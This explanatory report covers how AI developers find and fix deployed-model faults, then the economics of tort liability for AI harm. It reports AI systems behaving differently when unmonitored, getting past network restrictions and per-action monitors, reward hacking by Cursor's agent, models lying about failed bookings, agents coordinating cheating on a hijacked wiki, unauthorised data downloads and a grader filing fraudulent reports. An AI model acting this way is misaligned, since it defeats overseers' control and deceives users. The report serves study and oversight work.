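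Good test results also show little if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI points out that a model whose good behaviour depends on believing it is monitored will behave well only when it believes this. A model handling sensitive data, for example, might conclude that nobody keeps logs and act differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during real use and audits by people trying to provoke misconduct.

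The most convincing sign that the penalty has removed the behaviour would be that the harmful outcomes become rarer on easy, hard and impossible tasks, and stay rare after further training and in settings with no sign of a monitor. If only the monitor's count of violations has fallen, the behaviour may still be there.

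## How does a reported error become a change in a deployed model?

Somebody has to notice the error and report it to people who can change the system. Those people then have to reproduce it, turn it into a test, fix it at one of the system's layers, check for side effects, release the new version and watch for the error to recur. A report can get lost at any step in this feedback loop.

### A macro that deleted too much

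*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request didn't specify whether the macro should clear a few cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and then complained in the chat that it had deleted all their data.

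A complaint like this can easily stay in the chat, where it affects only the next few answers. Sheahan's method, developed at OpenAI, finds possible problems without relying on user reports. AI judges read past conversations, from users whose settings allow it, and pick out those in which the user's mood got worse. They then look for anything ChatGPT did that might explain the change, and group similar cases. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

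The judges found some errors that users seemed not to have noticed. But the search starts from users who react badly, so it will probably miss errors that please people. In another of Sheahan's examples, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and stuck to its answer when the user objected. Someone in another country might have believed the answer, and the conversation would then have looked like a success.

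Sheahan doesn't report what OpenAI did about the macro, but a repair would start with engineers running the same request again. A model's answers to the same request can vary, so one good answer proves little. If the model writes the destructive version 5% of the time, engineers who run the request 20 times have a 36% chance of never seeing it. They would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. They also need to reproduce the conditions that trigger the error. The history bug in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so an engineer who opened a fresh session would have found nothing wrong.

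The next step is to write a test. A test that used only this user's words would show only whether the model could handle one sentence. A better test would include ambiguous requests to delete emails, files and database records, and a model would pass if it asked first or kept a copy. It would also include clear requests that the model should carry out without asking, because otherwise a model could pass by asking about every request. Sheahan's list of faults includes an assistant that ended eight messages in a row with the same question instead of taking the obvious next step.

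After the release, the company can compare complaints from users of the new version with complaints from users still on the old one. Comparing the number of complaints before and after the release is less reliable, since complaints may fall because people asked for fewer macros that week.

### Rollback, prompt, filter or retraining

The choice of layer determines how soon users get a correction and which users get it.

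| Remedy | Speed | Reach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to older weights | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | Everyone whose product runs the faulty version on the developer's servers | Removes the update's improvements, and can't fix a fault that the older version shares |
| Prompt change | Hours or less | One product | The model may not follow the new line reliably, and the line may affect other answers |
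| Output filter | Hours or days for a simple rule, longer for a filter that needs training | Products that use the filter | Stops only what it recognises, and may block good answers |
| Further training | Five hours at Cursor; about ten weeks between major GPT-4o updates | Every product that adopts the new weights | May change behaviour that nobody meant to change |

In the macro case, rolling back to an older model would help only if that model was more careful about deleting things. Developers could add a line to ChatGPT's system prompt telling the model to ask first, but it would apply only in ChatGPT. A filter could block any code containing a delete command, but it would also block many macros that people want. Further training could teach the model a general habit of checking before doing something irreversible, and that habit would carry over to every product that uses the retrained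 model.

Companies can use the quick remedies to gain time for the slow ones. In the sycophancy episode, OpenAI changed the prompt, then restored the old weights, and promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to make further changes to its training methods and system prompts. The rollback worked because OpenAI ran the model on servers it controlled. A developer that has let people download its weights can publish a corrected version, but it can't withdraw the faulty one.

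### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

The fullest public account of a developer carrying out this whole process is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). It describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. OpenAI allowed its staff limited use of the model and monitored what it did. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

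In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them to a public page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and spent an hour getting past restrictions meant to keep it off the public internet. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but no change to the model could make the result private again, because other participants had already seen it and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

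In another case, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. OpenAI's existing controls judged each action separately, so they could miss a series of actions that each looked acceptable but that nobody would have approved as a whole.

OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the failures. It found that the model got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and trained the model to remember them better. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session so the user can decide whether the work should continue. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

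OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

This is decent evidence that the changes helped, but OpenAI didn't say how many situations it replayed, what share of unwanted actions the safeguards caught before and after, or how often they interrupted harmless work. It said the first version was deliberately cautious and that OpenAI was still reducing unnecessary interruptions. The replay tested the safeguards together, so it can't show how much the memory training and the monitor each contributed. OpenAI says only that the training kept the model aligned for longer, and that better results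 on the new tests were associated with safer behaviour in use.

A small replay can't rule out a fairly common fault. If OpenAI had replayed ten situations and seen no serious failure, the model could still fail seriously in about a quarter of such situations. OpenAI also points out that the model doesn't do the same thing every time, so some of the original misbehaviour may have failed to recur by chance.

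The severity ratings also call for some caution. One "low-severity" action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage only because it happened to time out.

The Foretellix CTO Blog (2026), whose author spent decades testing computer chips and self-driving vehicles, criticises the repair for staying too close to the known incidents. The Model Spec already had a rule for the GitHub case: an explicit instruction from the people in charge outranks one that the model finds in its task materials. OpenAI's account never mentions it. The blog also found that OpenAI's public tests for the Model Spec had 47 prompts for the general clause on conflicting instructions, but none for the clause on authority that users delegate to outside material or the two clauses on confirming before an irreversible action. OpenAI says it measures the behaviour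 of agents with internal tests, so the real gap in testing may be smaller.

The blog recommends a method from chip testing. Engineers would list the features of a situation that could matter, such as where the conflicting instruction comes from (the person in charge, the task materials or an untrusted source), whether the action is reversible, and when the conflict arises (early, midway or late in the task). Those three features alone give 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, and a replay of the GitHub incident covers one of them. Engineers would test all 18, train the model where it did badly, and test it again on situations not used in training.

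### Why OpenAI's tests missed the flattery

OpenAI put the sycophantic GPT-4o update through its usual checks before releasing it in April 2025. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI later concluded that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

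The combined update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable results over their impressions and released the update, which it has since called the wrong decision.

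The testers' report reached people with the power to act on it, but they did not act. The report had no measurements to support it, and the figures that weighed against it included users' ratings, which OpenAI used in judging the trial. Training the model partly on users' ratings had made it too eager for approval, so a trial judged partly by ratings was unlikely to reveal the fault.

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when users rated the model favourably and the evidence of a problem was only qualitative.

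### Hearts, thumbs and false bookings

Approval is a poor substitute for correctness because people often ask questions when they don't know the answer. When Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, its answer seemed clear and helpful, and he might well have given it a thumbs-up. He discovered the error only when the airline refused to pay. By then, a developer that trained on user ratings could already have rewarded the model for that answer.

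Ratings are also rare, and the people who give them aren't a random sample of users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta studied the heart that users of the company's chatbot can attach to an answer. Users attach one to about 0.1% of messages, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then used this model, together with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train versions of Llama 3.

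In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving the predicted hearts a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and giving them three times that weight raised it by 28%. Safety and helpfulness scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell more with the heavier weight. The paper's introduction says the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which its results contradict.

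When heart reactions were given too much weight in training, the model began to end its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so the model had presumably learned to imitate the end of one. The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data hardly helped.

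The reward model predicted users' approval very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. These problems arose because approval was the wrong thing to maximise on its own.

An older experiment had a much worse result. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book tickets with a tool that always failed, but they couldn't see the failure. They tended to give bad feedback when the model admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

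In another setting, the model acted as a therapist for simulated users who had harmful urges, such as to use drugs. Some users rewarded the model for encouraging these urges. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encourage their urges, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. The harm would barely show in an average over all users.

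Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Having an AI judge remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation, much as penalties from a flawed monitor can lead a model to conceal its misconduct. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and concede that some of the settings were unrealistic, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in real products. Even so, the results show that a developer shouldn't rely on general safety tests to find out what a model has learned from user feedback.

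### Retraining every few hours

Cursor avoids some of these problems by training on what programmers do with its models' output. Whether a programmer deletes a piece of code is better evidence of its quality than whether they click a heart.

Its simplest reward is for Tab, the model that suggests code as the user types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

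0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favours showing a suggestion only when the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) shows that the model made almost the same number of accepted suggestions per request as before. The gain came from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want.

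Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a more complicated reward, and Jackson and colleagues describe two ways the model exploited it. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the low score. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward again.

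The second case shows the risk of fixing the Excel macro error by rewarding a model for asking questions. A model that never asks will sometimes delete the wrong data, but if the reward for asking is too large, the model will ask questions instead of doing the work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in real use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and react when it isn't. That is plausible for faults that users can see, but Composer's users mostly give their feedback within an hour of an edit, and a security hole may go unnoticed for months. Training on those early reactions therefore rewards code that looks right at first, even if it has a serious flaw. Cursor's tests before each release protect users only against the problems they cover.

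### Training on particular errors

A developer can also collect specific errors, write better answers and train the model on those answers. How well this works depends on whether the error is a single wrong fact or part of a wider pattern.

Correcting a single fact in a model's weights is hard. *The Mirage of Model Editing*, by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), tested methods that adjust the weights to replace one fact with another. Earlier research had reported success rates of around 97%, but the researchers found a rate of 38.5% when they asked questions in a realistic way, mainly because the earlier tests had given the model parts of the correct answer while it was answering. The methods also broke down when the researchers applied 1,000 corrections one after another. For a fact such as an airline's refund policy, a deployer will usually do better to put the current policy in the model's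 input, where the deployer can also update it later.

Habits spread more easily, whether good or bad. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the answers contained insecure code without saying so. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the requests in the training examples said the insecure code was for a computer security class. The effect of the flawed code therefore depended on what it implied about the assistant that wrote it. Training a model on carelessly checked "corrections" could do more damage than the original errors did.

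The repair can also extend beyond the examples used in training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model damaged in this way. OpenAI's memory training for its long-running model relied on the same kind of generalisation, since it was meant to improve instruction-following across long tasks, not just in the incidents staff had seen.

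Further training can also make a model lose older skills. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, compared training on example answers with reinforcement learning. When both methods brought a model to the same level on a new task, reinforcement learning made it forget less. How much it forgot depended on how far training had moved its answers on the new task from its original ones. Small corrections are therefore safer than large ones, and a developer that trains a model to be careful with spreadsheets should also check that it can still do unrelated tasks, such as writing a poem or solving an equation.

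### Reports from outside the company

People outside an AI company often find faults first, but they may not know whom to tell or whether the company will threaten them with legal action for testing its product. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing from software security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report vulnerabilities. It recommends standard report forms, rules of conduct for researchers, and a shared system for passing each report to everyone it affects. It also recommends that companies set up programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and legally protect researchers who act in good faith.

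The shared system matters because one fault can appear in many places. If a researcher tells an airline that its chatbot invents refund rules, the airline may change its prompt, but the model's developer and the hundred other companies that use the model may never hear about the fault.

Public databases of AI incidents could help to spread news of failures, but they have serious gaps. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains that these databases rely heavily on news reports, so they favour dramatic cases and can take weeks or months to record one. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the research organisation METR, has another source of bias. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests, took 24 from public documents and received 2 anonymously from companies. Of the 24 public cases,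 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models. That probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others, and a database that ranked companies by such counts would punish them for being open. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious incidents.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for incidents on social media instead. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI and some form of scheming and that included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. Scheming means that a system secretly pursues aims its users don't share. Software screened the posts, scored the evidence out of nine and merged duplicates. The 183,420 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 yielded 698 incidents that scored at least five. Some involved scheming, while others involved only related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction.

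Those figures don't mean that models misbehave in 0.4% of conversations, because the search picked out posts that were likely to describe misbehaviour, and people never post most of their conversations. Screenshots can also be fake, though links to a conversation on the company's own site are much harder to forge. Incidents per month rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. More discussion therefore can't easily explain the whole increase, but wider use of agents might.

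This method can find an incident within minutes of somebody posting it, but it doesn't ensure that anyone fixes the fault. Publicity sometimes leads to a fix. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention an incident, first reported on X, that forced the coding company Replit to update its agent.

### The wiki that agents took over

In late August 2026, researchers Sydney Von Arx, of the nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for unauthorised AI activity when they came across DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there. The agents had been using the site as a message board to share answers and ways of cheating on tasks. About half had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as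 "OpenAIResearcher".

The dates can be reconstructed from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the ten years before the agents first wrote to it on 24 May. In June a moderator noticed and began deleting pages, and the agents made backups. On 21 June visitors from OpenAI's own network started browsing the site, and the editing stopped the next day.

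The timing suggests that someone at OpenAI found the problem and stopped it quickly. But the public didn't hear about it until 4 September, when the researchers published their report. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's first statement didn't say when the company had learned of the activity. People familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

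OpenAI explained that it had classified the episode as research. It had traditionally described misaligned behaviour in research publications and in the documents that accompany new models. It instead handled the break-in at Hugging Face through its process for security incidents, and SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI disclosed it the next day. So how staff classified an incident determined whether outsiders heard about it, even when the agents had disrupted somebody else's website.

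Publication brought in more reports. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who continued to find other sites that agents had used. Incident databases also recorded the episode, though not always accurately. The OECD's monitor, which uses AI to write its summaries, has at least two entries for it. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the episode to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says it started in May 2023. Both years are wrong, and an incident count based on these entries would include the same event twice.

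American law didn't require OpenAI to disclose the episode. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when, according to Nolan. Such a report doesn't necessarily reach the moderator who had to clean up the site.

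On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of model misalignment and adopted a voluntary procedure for reporting such cases, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The procedure covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Any employee can flag a case for OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, according to Fried and Sabin's (2026) *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish a case can take it to senior leaders.

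The procedure would have given the wiki episode a route to disclosure that it lacked. But the slowest track is mainly for complicated cases that involve third parties, and the wiki episode was one of those. The deadlines also don't help until somebody notices the incident. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. The four most recently added incidents all dated from June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September.

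One of those four shows how an unnoticed error can become part of a model's training. An internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission, after the site initially refused its request. The automated grader marked some of the responses as correct. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whom Forlini quotes, thinks graders may have contributed to the Hugging Face break-in by rewarding undetected cheating in earlier training.

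In response, OpenAI improved its grading, cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation. Cutting off internet access is the most dependable of these changes, provided the block holds, because it doesn't rely on a grader or monitor to detect misconduct. Graders can misbehave too. In the latest incident on OpenAI's list, from 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation.

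## How would liability change what developers do?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much to spend on preventing harm. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, gives them a financial reason to spend more. In the United States and other common-law countries, most claims for this kind of harm fall under tort law, which lets injured people sue even if they have no contract with whoever injured them.

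Economists treat the developer's decision as a choice of safeguard spending, x, that minimises

x + q × p(x) × H

where p(x) is the probability of harm at that level of spending, H is the cost of the harm, and q is the share of it that the developer expects to pay. Suppose the harm would cost $10 million and the developer can choose between three levels of spending.

| Safeguard spending | Probability of harm | Developer's total cost if it pays for all harm | Developer's total cost if it pays for 30% |
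|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $5 million | $1.5 million |
| $1 million | 20% | $3 million | $1.6 million |
| $3 million | 15% | $4.5 million | $3.45 million |

In this economic model, a developer that pays for all the harm it causes spends $1 million on safety. That is also the best amount for society as a whole, because the first million prevents $3 million of expected harm, while the next two million would prevent only another $500,000. Full liability therefore doesn't lead the developer to make the safest possible product.

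If victims recover only 30% of the harm, the developer saves $100,000 by not buying the safeguard, and expected harm rises from $2 million to $5 million. With these figures, the developer buys the safeguard only if it expects to pay for more than a third of the harm.

### Harm that nobody pays for

Victims may not know that AI contributed to their injury. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal somebody's bank login. Victims who do find out still have to prove the connection. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a victim suing over careless testing must show that better testing would have prevented the injury, for example because the developer would have held the model back. Some American courts relax this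 requirement when a manufacturer has failed to give a warning, and let the jury presume that the victim would have followed it.

Developers can also make causation harder to prove by publishing a model's weights. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can log what people do with it, but if it publishes the weights, the victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan notes that this rewards the riskier kind of release.

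Other victims win their case but can't collect the full award. If a developer has only $3 million to pay claims, however much it spends on safeguards, a $10 million judgment would bring in only $3 million. The developer's expected costs are then the same as in the last column of the table, so it again buys no safeguards.

These two problems need different remedies. If a solvent developer escapes payment in 70% of cases, courts can multiply damages by 1/0.3 in the other 30%. The developer then pays $33.3 million in those cases, which averages $10 million per harm, so the safeguard is again worth buying. Multiplying the damages has no effect on a developer that has only $3 million.

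### Charging for near misses

A large enough catastrophe would leave even the richest developer unable to pay for the harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to charge for such risks earlier, by awarding punitive damages when a smaller incident reveals them. Punitive damages come on top of compensation, and courts normally reserve them for outrageous or reckless conduct.

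In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. A company could afford to compensate them, and the incident also shows that the system deceives people in ways its developers never intended. A system that waited might have hidden this fault until it could do far more damage.

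Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's punitive award:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for. CP is this victim's compensation, and CT is the total compensation for all the victims. EP measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of EP across all the injuries.

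Suppose releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, N is $80 billion. A victim owed a tenth of the total compensation would receive $8 billion, or $4 billion if precautions against that injury were half as relevant to the catastrophe as the average. Many developers couldn't pay such awards, so the proposal can run into the same problem it is meant to solve.

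Weil acknowledges that the amount of harm punitive damages could cover depends on how often near misses occur. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten near misses the limit would fall to ten times that loss.

Juries would also need an estimate of N. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate the chance that the system is capable of each one and the chance that it would act on that capability. But if one expert puts the overall risk at one in a million and another at one in ten thousand, the damages would differ by a factor of 100. Weil agrees that evaluators would need better methods.

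The proposal could also lead developers to suppress the small incidents that warn of larger ones. A developer owes no punitive damages if no small incident reaches court, so it could train a model not to manipulate trial volunteers and leave the underlying fault in place. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this danger and says it makes the EP term especially important, because the term gives developers a reason to concentrate on the injuries most closely linked to catastrophe. But the term only affects awards in cases that somebody brings, so it can't help if no warning incidents are left.

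### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants them to treat the development of the most advanced AI the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a law that would impose strict liability on this development only for catastrophic harm.

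If courts make no mistakes and victims recover all their losses, strict liability and negligence lead developers to buy the same safeguard. Under strict liability, the developer in the $10 million example spends $1 million on the safeguard and expects to pay $2 million in damages. Under negligence, a court would regard buying the safeguard as reasonable care, since it prevents more harm than it costs, so a developer that buys it owes no damages.

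The rules have different effects when victims recover only 30% of the harm. Under strict liability, buying nothing is then $100,000 cheaper than buying the safeguard. Under negligence, buying nothing still costs an expected $1.5 million, but the developer buys the safeguard because it costs only $1 million and removes all liability.

Ramakrishnan makes a similar argument about catastrophes. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The table shows the costs under each of the three safety regimes he describes, and under none.

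| Cost of safety regime | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus all expected harm | Cost plus the developer's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the $200 million regime, but under strict liability the developer chooses the $10 million one, since it can't lose more than its $5 billion. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give it a significant incentive to adopt the two stronger regimes. By his figures, the incentive would be enough only for the $50 million regime, which would cost the developer less than $60 million if adopting it removed all liability. The $200 million regime would cost more than it could save, so a developer that cared only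 about money would adopt it only if required to.

Strict liability is more clearly better at limiting the amount of risky activity. Suppose a release would earn the developer $2.5 million before it pays for safeguards or damages, and would still cause $2 million of expected harm with the $1 million safeguard. Under negligence, the developer owes no damages if it uses the safeguard, so it makes $1.5 million and goes ahead. Under strict liability, it would lose $500,000, so it cancels. Cancelling is right if nobody else benefits from the release. If other people would gain $4 million that the developer can't charge them for, cancelling loses a net benefit of $3.5 million.

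Weil argues that negligence suits rarely question the activity itself. After a road accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the decision to release a dangerous model as negligent in itself. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. That precedent would help against a reckless release, but it would probably not stop one like the release above, where the expected harm only modestly exceeds the benefit.

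Negligence also requires courts to know more than strict liability does. Under either rule, a court must establish what caused the harm and how much it cost, but under negligence it must also decide which safeguards the developer should have used. That means estimating what those safeguards would have cost and how well they would have worked. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, observes that software engineers have never agreed on what counts as reasonable practice. He suggests that courts could judge AI developers by the customs of their profession, as they judge doctors.

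Choi still prefers negligence because it directs attention to the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. He argues that strict liability and lawsuits over defective products focus on the technology, which lets engineers distance themselves from the harm. In a negligence case, engineers may have to explain in court what they did and what others in their field usually do. Ramakrishnan adds that victims who must prove carelessness have a reason to uncover a company's internal decisions, and that the resulting damage to its reputation may deter the company more than paying compensation.

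One proposal would make negligence easier for victims to prove in clear cases. If a model did something that would be a crime or serious wrong for a person, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could infer negligence without technical evidence. The developer could then try to prove it had been careful. This seems a sensible compromise, because the outside experts who could provide technical evidence often have ties to AI companies or depend on them for access to models. But the easier it is for victims to win without evidence of carelessness, the less they need to look for it.

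### A reason not to look

Under both rules, Ramakrishnan's most serious worry is that when a company tests its model for dangers, it creates records that may later help victims prove what caused their injuries. The records may also show that the company knew of the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages.

In the $10 million example, suppose victims would recover 10% of the harm if the developer never tested its model, and 60% if test records existed. Without testing or safeguards, the developer expects to pay $500,000. If it tests the model and buys the $1 million safeguard, it expects to pay $2.2 million under strict liability or $1 million under negligence. Even the negligence figure is twice what it would expect to pay without testing or safeguards.

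In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that good records protect a careful company. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that documenting safety decisions can reduce an operator's liability and help it get insurance. But American AI developers have much more freedom to decide what to investigate than nuclear operators, who can't choose to know nothing about their reactors because regulators inspect them.

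Lawmakers could instead make it more expensive for developers to remain ignorant of harm. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, or that don't employ independent auditors. In the strict liability example, testing would become the cheaper choice only if damages for an untested model were more than 4.4 times the normal amount. He also suggests making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had no independent auditors.

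Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that binding safety rules might be premature and that lawmakers should build on tort law instead, but he now writes that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

### Useful products and late judgments

Liability can also discourage useful behaviour. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If its developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to harm themselves, it might train the model to refuse nearly all such questions, including those from worried parents. Under a negligence rule, the developer would pay only if giving the information was unjustified.

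Weil replies that if a product's benefits are much larger than its risks, customers will pay enough to cover the damages. Where other people benefit without paying, he suggests that governments subsidise the developer. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how the model responds to a question about doses, because answering could still lead to a lawsuit and refusing could not.

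Small aircraft show what liability can do to an industry. American sales fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, while lawsuits against manufacturers increased. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small planes more than 18 years old. FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover* reports that government auditors considered the law the most important reason for the industry's recovery, though not the only one.

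Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, fears the same for software, which has largely escaped liability. He proposes that AI systems negotiate contracts between developers and business customers. A florist might get generous cover and a hospital much less, and in return the developer would be protected from lawsuits. A reader objected that bystanders never sign these contracts. Ball's plan would let the contracts compensate them, but the two companies have little reason to offer much unless the law requires it.

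Another objection is that courts act only after somebody has been hurt. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a case can take years or decades, and that most viable claims end in settlements, which create no precedent. Some harms, such as interference in an election, may give nobody the right to sue. The prospect of a lawsuit can still change behaviour beforehand, but only if developers can predict roughly what courts will expect of them. After a disaster, liability can make matters worse. A developer facing bankruptcy has little left to lose, and Ramakrishnan warns that it might gamble on a risky new model to save itself.

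In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) treats liability as the main instrument, whereas van der Merwe and colleagues would use it to support regulation. His main reason is that liability directly addresses what he considers the core problem, which is that AI companies can put other people at risk without bearing the cost. He also argues that developers understand their systems better than any regulator, and that liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge. But he accepts that governments may need to approve models before release if near misses prove rare.

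### What insurers can and can't do

Insurance makes a developer pay regularly for the risk of a lawsuit that may be far off. In the $10 million example with full compensation, an insurer with no other costs would charge a developer $5 million without safeguards and $2 million with them, so spending $1 million on safeguards would cut the premium by $3 million. If the insurer couldn't check the safeguards, it would have to charge the same premium either way.

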